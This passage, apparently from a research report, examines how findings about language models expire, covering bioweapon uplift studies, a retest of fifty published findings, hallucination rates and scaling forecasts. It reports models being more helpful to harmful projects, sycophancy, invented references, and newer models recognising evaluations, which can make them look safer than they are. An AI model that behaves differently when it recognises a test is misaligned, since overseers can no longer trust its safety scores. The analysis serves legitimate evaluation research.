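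The researchers gave the models images of word lists and asked for the ink colours. The journal's press release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*, reports that GPT-4o was 91% accurate on lists of five mismatched words, 57% on ten and 15% on forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. The published version also covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, with similar results. None of these was available when the preprint came out, so the researchers must have added them later.

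These additions answer Roose's objection to the Oxford trial, at least for models up to August 2025, by showing that the weakness didn't disappear with the next generation. But the press release doesn't show whether the weakness shrank, because it gives no separate scores or reasoning settings for the later models. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that the later models scored near 0% on the mismatched words in lists that also contain matching ones, but it doesn't break down their scores by list length.

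Which results carried over also depends on what the test is for. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that models which write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly. Patel doesn't count this, or the use of a chain of thought, because both avoid the conflict the test is meant to create, much as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. That is reasonable for studying how a model's attention works, but someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can read off forty ink colours should count both, and the earlier result may no longer hold for that purpose.

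## Studies of GPT-4's help with biological weapons, and what later models showed

Relying on an out-of-date finding could do the most harm when the subject is biological weapons. If a government relaxes because an old model gave would-be attackers little help, it may overlook a newer model that gives them a lot. If developers overestimate how much a model helps attackers, they may block legitimate research.

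In January 2024, OpenAI and the American policy institute RAND each published a study of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Both studies compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

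Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

The lack of statistical significance depends partly on how many comparisons OpenAI made. When researchers run many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they require stronger evidence from each one. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups, for example, would make 50 comparisons and lower the threshold to 0.001. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. It isn't sound to pick out one comparison after seeing the results, but the results still fall far short of showing that GPT-4 had no effect.

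OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, even though missing a real danger may do much more harm when the risk is biological weapons.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. So the experts' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from GPT-4. Neither group's version could browse the web or run code.

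### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which researchers played attackers. Twelve teams of three worked on four fictional scenarios over seven weeks, for up to 80 hours per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot. RAND used two models available in summer 2023 but did not name them.

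Eight experts judged how feasible each plan was, four from a biological and four from an operational point of view, on a scale from 1 to 9. The two scores were then combined:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological feasibility} \times \text{operational feasibility}}$$

A plan that scores 5 in one area and 1 in the other gets 2.2 overall, while a plan that scores 3 in both gets 3, so a high score in one area can't fully make up for a low score in the other.

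Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52 (p = 0.64). A gap at least this large would be common even if chatbots made no difference. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better, so the results don't rule out a gain of half a point, even for the models tested.

Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. That estimate looks too low, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect. The sample would need to be about twenty times as large.

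Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team skilled at getting around safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, but mainly because it read the academic literature diligently. The experts also didn't discuss its plan jointly, a step that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a chatbot.

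One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. To that extent, the exercise measured the model's refusals rather than its knowledge.

### How an inconclusive result became "no effect"

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with, which is a strong conclusion to draw from only twelve teams. They called it "an open question" whether this would remain true, because they had not measured how far the task exceeded the models' abilities. DailyAI quoted Mouton's warning that future models might be able to help.

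Summaries of the study were less careful. RAND wrote in its abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This is defensible, since a study this small can measure only large changes. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the final report and press release concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the results, because the exercise had tested only planning.

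A February 2024 forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, described RAND as having found that language models have no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons, and its title attributed a similar finding to OpenAI. But nobody in either study had tried to make anything, and OpenAI had reported a small gain.

### A virology test on which models overtook experts

In 2025, reasoning models began to beat experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical knowledge developed by the nonprofit SecureBio. It asks what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions and that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that the leading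 reasoning model beat 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

The experts' 22% score partly reflects strict marking. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get only about 21% (0.8⁷) of seven-statement questions right. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues.

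Whether a model beats experts depends on the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that every model tested, including GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40% on a different set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. But on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model, including the newer reasoning models, scored below the median expert's 42%.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

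In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. They included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need these measures. It said it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 did, but its policy requires them unless it has established that a model is far enough below a danger threshold.

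Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

Anthropic presents this result as an important update to a 2023 experiment with a similar design, a description that matches RAND's study. The trial is reasonable evidence that Claude 4 helps people plan, because it had its own control group. It is weaker evidence of how much models had improved since 2023, because RAND's teams also had to deal with refusals and worked for weeks instead of days. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

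OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI defines "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that small improvements could add up to a dangerous one.

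The seven outside experts who tried ChatGPT Agent thought it would mainly help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it got some details wrong, in ways that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

Fortune (2025) reported that the classification means the model can give novices meaningful help and enable them to create known biological threats, but OpenAI had not said that it could. The report treats a precaution as a finding of danger, which is the reverse of the mistake people made with RAND's result. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The following month, OpenAI put the main reasoning model in GPT-5 in the same category.

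### Written questions and laboratory work

Two studies from February 2026 show how much the result depends on the task. Both compared novices who had leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues gave people tasks to do on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with help from models and sometimes without. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%.

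*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus. They had no human guidance, and the LLMs ran without safety classifiers. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks.

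| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Cell culture, one of the core laboratory tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row compares five people out of 76 with four out of 77, so it is very weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. That would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

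Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

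Even so, the laboratory trial probably rules out a gain as large as the 5.4-fold rise in scores on the written test. Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected a bigger effect, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. High test scores were therefore a poor guide to what novices would achieve in a laboratory. RAND's result was also a poor guide to what later models could do.

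Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all the written tasks, but the confidence interval shows that this figure is an odds ratio. The novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. On one long task, where everyone received the key scientific paper, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. A model may help much less when its user already has the right source, although this task also had an incomplete prompt and some refusals.

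The novices often did not use the models effectively. On several written tests, models alone scored higher than people using them, as in the Oxford medical trial. In the laboratory, heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Assessments of newer models

Recent assessments of newer models mostly measure knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the language model Beam among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test. It also warns that the test doesn't measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam answered only the questions that don't need images, so its score can't be compared directly with scores on the full test.

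The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. Someone would still have to carry out those protocols.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that experts who had tested chatbots for AI companies were alarmed by the results. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, found one chatbot's suggestions "chilling", partly because it volunteered steps he hadn't asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Tests like these can show that safeguards failed, but not how much the chatbots added, because nobody gave the same task to a group with only the internet.

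Governments and companies are acting while the evidence is incomplete. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

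### Is the risk overstated or understated?

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI thinks many people overestimate the near-term risk. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions has never been the hard part. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that an attacker must succeed at many steps in a row. With seven steps and a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. If a model made one step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 1.6%.

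This argument depends on models helping with only a few steps. If a model multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.4, close to the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task, each step would have a 70% chance of success and the whole chain would have an 8% chance, ten times the original figure. There is no sign in the trial's results that gains multiply in this way. The estimated increase for completing all three core tasks was 1.32-fold, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

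Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and use inadequate benchmarks, which may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, but a chemistry case can't settle how hard the biology is.

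The laboratory trial provides better evidence for their view, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. In a small pilot by Anthropic in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, with or without Claude.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between getting one combined answer and searching for the pieces yourself. But OpenAI found in the 2024 trial that even dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and GPT-4 did not save the participants time.

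The disagreement is largely about why novices with models failed in the laboratory. SecureBio and RAND researchers analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The researchers concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. More accurate models could help novices considerably more if bad advice was the main obstacle, but would make less difference if the main obstacle was hands-on skill. Repeating the trial with a 2026 model would help distinguish between these explanations, but nobody appears to have published such a trial.

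## Fifty published findings retested, and behaviour that got worse

Retesting most findings about language models takes little more than the original prompts and access to newer models. This allowed Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, to retest 50 findings for a study they published in November 2026. Besides the 44% that had expired, they found a few that had become stronger. Other studies have found that newer models did worse than the ones they replaced.

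### How a finding expires

The 50 findings come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises an article in Nature. They range from letter counting to cultural bias. Queen and Zou ran the same set-up for each finding on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They compared each result with the original paper's, using a relative effect size that works roughly like this:

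$$e = \frac{\text{effect in the later model}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou then fitted a trend line through the models' values by release date and read off its value at 30 September 2026. They count a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains at that point. Because they judge by the trend line, a finding can count as expired even if the effect is still strong in some of the models.

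| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | miscounting letters, errors in arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | vulnerability to jailbreaks, inventing names of software packages, favouring longer answers when judging |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | favouring their own text when judging, praising what the user already likes, producing uneven "random" numbers |

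One expired finding has reversed. Earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI, but the trend line now points to a preference for those written by humans.

UA.News reports that the findings that expired did so an average of about 16 months after publication. The fastest to expire, that models overcomplicate simple mathematical problems, lasted about six weeks. The finding that models disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The average excludes the 28 findings that were still above the cut-off in September 2026, some of which were less than a year old, so 16 months isn't the typical lifetime of a finding.

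Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. That makes 11 out of 20, compared with 11 out of 30 for all other subjects, but with so few findings this difference could easily be chance. The expired findings are mostly about mistakes with a clear right answer, which developers can measure and train away. Those that persisted or strengthened mostly concern preferences, where it is less obvious what a model should have done.

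### Invented references

One of the expired findings comes from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and checked whether its references were real. They found that 55% were fabricated. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented references. In their case study, the rate for the best current models is at or close to zero, although some other models still invent references.

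This improvement is much larger than the "expired" label requires. If e is the new rate divided by the old one, a model that invented 11% of its references would still meet the cut-off (0.2 × 55%). A student with 30 references from that model would have about three fake ones. Readers therefore need to know the remaining rate for other expired findings too, along with the verdict.

Invented references in published research have become more common. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, led two audits of them. The first covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a nonexistent work, compared with one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The second audit covered 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering,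 materials science and computer science, and found a smaller rise, from about one in 1,600 to one in 435.

Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) gives more detail on the second audit. Software checked 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and flagged 1,135 of them. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. Some flags were therefore false alarms, and the audit missed any invented reference without a DOI. It can't show that a language model produced every fake, but human carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a more than threefold rise in about three years.

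Topaz's explanation, according to UA.News, is that more researchers now use language models, and not always the newest ones. The number of affected papers depends on how many authors get references from a model, how often the model invents them and how often nobody checks them. If 20 times as many authors use a model that invents references half as often, the number of fakes still rises tenfold.

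The audits stop in February and March 2026, and researchers wrote most of the audited papers in 2025 or earlier. The newest models in Queen and Zou's study came out in September 2026, so the audits can't show whether such models have reduced the problem. The two results are compatible because Queen and Zou tested what current models do when prompted, while the audits examined what reached journals from a mixture of older systems.

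This happens to AI experts too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Cho Kyung-hyun, a leading AI researcher at New York University, apologised after a paper he co-authored, which a major AI conference had accepted, turned out to contain invented references. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the biomedical audit, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that the existing fake references won't disappear when AI improves.

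In their case study, Queen and Zou count references to works that don't exist. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. If a model stopped inventing papers but still cited real ones for results they don't contain, a finding about invented references would no longer hold, but the inaccurate citations would remain.

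### How much the 44% can support

The 50 findings are not a random sample of the literature. Researchers widely cite striking findings, but developers also hear about striking failures and try to fix them. Letter counting is an example, since "How many r's are in strawberry?" became a popular joke about chatbots. Less famous weaknesses may last longer. Even if the sample were random, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 30% to 58% for the true share.

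Most of the expired findings are also about things that models failed to do. The 44% is therefore no reason to doubt that later models can do what GPT-4 could do, and discounting every older result by the same amount would be a mistake.

The original paper may also have overstated a striking effect, as the GSM-Symbolic retest showed for irrelevant details. If so, a later test would find a smaller effect even if models had not changed. Queen and Zou's reproduction checks matter here because their main panel starts in July 2024 and contains none of the models that papers in 2023 tested. The trend line alone therefore can't distinguish a weakness that faded from one that the original paper exaggerated.

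The study's main strength is that it gave every model the same prompts, which makes the results comparable. But those prompts were written to expose weaknesses in older models. In a talk about Zou's earlier study of GPT-4, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether such a test measures a property of the model or an artefact of the prompt. That question also applies when scores improve, because a new model may handle the published wording, which could by now be in its training data, and still fail when a different prompt poses the same difficulty.

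This seems to have happened with one of the expired findings, that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. *Who Flips?* tested seven frontier models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. After each correct answer, the researchers gave the model a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models switched to the wrong option 17.5% to 97.3% of the time, depending on the model.

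These arguments avoided open social pressure, so the test differs from one in which a user simply objects. Researchers at University College London and UNESCO ran a test closer to the latter, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). They asked 15 models to assess common misconceptions about climate change. Introducing the user as a climate scientist or a sceptic made no difference to accuracy. When the user disagreed and kept arguing, all 15 models gave way more often, and accuracy fell by 30 to 35%. In most cases the first objection was enough, and it could be as plain as "I don't think that's right".

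Neither study proves that Queen and Zou made a mistake, because the models and questions differed. But their verdict that this weakness no longer applies is safer to read as a claim about one set-up than about sycophancy in general. A user who relied on it and trusted a chatbot to keep its answer when challenged would be taking a considerable risk.

Queen and Zou's panel mixes large and small models, and the verdict from a trend line can depend on the mixture. Suppose an effect has nearly gone from large models (e = 0.05) but remains in small ones (e = 0.45). If half of the recent models are large, the average is 0.25 and the finding counts as weakened. If two-thirds are large, the average is 0.18 and it counts as expired. A reader interested in one product should check the result for that model, or at least for models of similar size, before relying on the trend line.

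Despite these reservations, the study is the broadest evidence available that findings about language models go out of date quickly. The general result doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. Only 11 of the 50 effects were still about as strong as in the original papers, or stronger.

### Tasks that arrive one message at a time

Some weaknesses have barely faded. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested what happens when a user gives the same task information in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts a list and mention two messages later that it should ignore capitalization.

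In their original tests, models did 39% worse when the task came in pieces. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, didn't solve the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest on newer models, using six kinds of task that include coding, mathematics and summarisation. The loss was still 33%. On Queen and Zou's scale that would be an effect size of about 0.85, so this finding carried over.

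Performance improved more in programming than on average, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Developers train reasoning models heavily on code, but the retest doesn't show that this caused the gain. Laban suspects the real losses are greater, because the tests used simple simulated users who never changed their minds.

Many benchmarks put everything into one prompt. Given this result, higher scores on them may not mean better answers for people who explain what they want gradually, as the participants in the Oxford medical trial did with their symptoms.

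### Newer models as judges of search results

Search engine developers need to know whether the passages their engines return are relevant to the query. They used to pay people to grade the passages, and many now use a language model instead. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested whether newer models grade better when the prompt stays the same.

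They used two public collections in which people had graded passages from 0 to 3, and two established methods of getting grades from a model. With the UMBRELA method, the model works through the criteria and gives a grade in response to a single prompt. With the EXAM method, a model first writes questions that a good passage should answer. The judge then rates how well the passage answers each one, and the ratings determine the grade. All versions within a model family used the same questions.

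The table shows how often some of the models gave exactly the human grade on the 2019 collection. For the single prompt, it also shows the correlation between each model's grades and the human grades, with 1 being perfect.

| | Single prompt, same grade | Single prompt, correlation | Question list, same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 0.61 | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% |
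| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.1% | 0.58 | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 0.54 | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8% | 0.55 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.1% | 0.54 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.1% | 0.59 | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 54.1% | 0.60 | 52.7% |

GPT-5 mini agreed with people much less often than GPT-4o mini did when given the single prompt, but more often when given the question list. Gemini Flash-Lite improved with both. Yu and colleagues found no consistent evidence that newer versions judge better. Random variation is unlikely to explain the results, since three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical results.

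The correlations suggest that the newer models did not get much worse at telling good passages from bad ones. For Qwen, exact agreement under the single prompt fell by 22 percentage points while the correlation hardly changed. A judge who marks most passages one grade too low would produce this pattern, because the order of the passages stays the same while few grades match. Yu and colleagues found that overly strict readings of the criteria caused some of the errors. They also found that models gave too much weight to one aspect of a passage or merely matched keywords, which are more serious faults.

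A newer model can do better on average and still make new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had got right.

These are all small or inexpensive models, so the study doesn't show that the leading models have become worse judges. But its findings affect how far researchers can compare evaluations over time, because language models now mark the answers in many tests, as GPT-5-mini did in La Malfa and colleagues' planning study. If an evaluator upgrades the marking model between two rounds, the scores may change even when the tested model hasn't.

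A 2025 study of 4,900 summaries of research papers found that newer chatbots overgeneralised results more than earlier ones did, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. DeepSeek, for instance, changed a statement that a procedure "was safe" to a claim that it "is a safe and effective treatment option". Asking chatbots for accuracy made overgeneralising about twice as likely, although the Claude models did well throughout.

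*The Moving Target* measured drift more systematically, testing three generations from each of four open model families on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by clearly more than chance would explain. The measure doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so it shows that an old trust score is unreliable for the next model, but not that models are becoming less trustworthy.

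### More answers, more false statements

The best-known step backwards came with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. PersonQA is an OpenAI test that asks for facts about public figures. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported how often each model answered correctly and how often it made something up:

| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

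o3 was more accurate than o1 and also made false statements about twice as often. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave no answer to about 37% and o3 to about 8%. Of the extra 29 points that o3 attempted, 12 went to correct answers and 17 to false ones. Whether that is progress depends on the user. Someone who can check each answer gains from o3's extra attempts, while someone who can't would be better off with o1.

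OpenAI and Anthropic found a similar trade-off in a joint exercise in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. The exercise ran the same tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no trained reasoning phase, and on o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is more useful than a comparison of scores from separate reports.

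In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, which did not allow browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more false statements. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved better than the models without reasoning training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 to help simulated users with harmful projects, and o3 was the only model that showed no worrying sycophancy. GPT-4.1 and o3 came out in the same month, so age can't explain the difference. GPT-4o's behaviour could therefore be worse than o3's in one respect and better in another.

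Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) reported that reasoning models had tended to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, more than their predecessors, but that GPT-5 went against this trend. GPT-5 also did better than OpenAI's earlier models on a benchmark of answers based on citations. A year later, Queen and Zou also found near-zero rates of invented references, though hallucinations in specialised subjects had weakened but not disappeared.

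Neither result comes from PersonQA, so they don't show how a current model would score there. They do make it unlikely that reasoning training inevitably makes a model less truthful. The problem did not grow in the release after o3, although a careful reader in 2025 could have concluded from o1 and o3 that it was growing with each generation.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these comparisons assume that a test still measures the same thing when a newer model takes it. That assumption weakens if the newer model is better at recognising that it is being tested. Evaluators often use invented scenarios with tidy details and an obvious temptation, and a model that has read many published tests may notice the resemblance. If it behaves differently when it does, the score mixes two kinds of behaviour:

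$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - p) \times b_{\text{unaware}} + p \times b_{\text{aware}}$$

Here p is the share of test cases that the model recognises, and the two b's are its rates of misbehaviour in the cases it doesn't recognise and in those it does. Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and never in a case they recognise. If the old model recognises 10% of the test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9%. If the new model recognises 60%, its measured rate is 4%. The new model looks more than twice as safe, although the two would behave identically in ordinary use. If the new model recognised 82%, its measured rate would be 1.8%, a fifth of the old model's, and the finding would have expired on Queen and Zou's scale.

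In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. It also scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised more of those tests, similar scores don't establish that the two models behave alike. The size of the distortion is unknown, because recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and a model may recognise one without showing it.

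Recognising a test is more likely to distort results on sycophancy, deception and refusal than results on ability, since knowing that a planning puzzle comes from a test doesn't supply the plan. The risk is higher for old behavioural tests whose prompts have been public for years. Six of Queen and Zou's eleven findings on sycophancy and deception count as expired, and some of that apparent improvement may come from newer models recognising the tests.

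## Predicting a new model from older ones

An old result that no longer holds for a new model can still be useful if scores change predictably from one model to the next. OpenAI made forecasts on this basis while training GPT-4, and most were accurate. Forecasts of reasoning models' scores based on earlier, non-reasoning models have been less accurate.

### GPT-4 from models a thousandth of its size

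OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls as a developer spends more computation on training, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the relationship with a formula:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation was used. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The resulting curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

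Few people care about loss itself, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of the computation, and the formula was:

$$-\text{mean}(\log \text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

If a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and k is 0.2, a model with 1,000 times the computation should solve it in about 56%. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

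The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because a curve can't be fitted to pass rates of zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. The method can't warn about abilities that no small model has yet shown, which is the warning a regulator would most like.

Trends can also change direction. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

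*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's formula to the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. All the constants in the formula depend on the number of attempts, so a curve fitted to single attempts can't predict the chance of at least one success in a hundred.

### Why the formula doesn't reach reasoning models

These formulas predict a model's performance only from the computation spent on pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 got far better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, after pre-training had finished, but the formulas would have given the same forecast before and after the reinforcement learning.

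Forecasting within a model family means assuming that the next model belongs to that family. A developer could fit a new curve to the computation spent on reinforcement learning, but this requires results from several reasoning models, and outsiders had none before September 2024.

### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models from different families, including models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows an idea from school examinations, where statisticians compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that they jointly fit all the known scores as well as possible:

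$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a = 1 and D = 3, the formula gives:

| Ability | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 4 points, then 22, 46 and 22. Someone who had seen only the first two results would think models were making no progress, and would then mistake the rise from 27% to 73% for a breakthrough.

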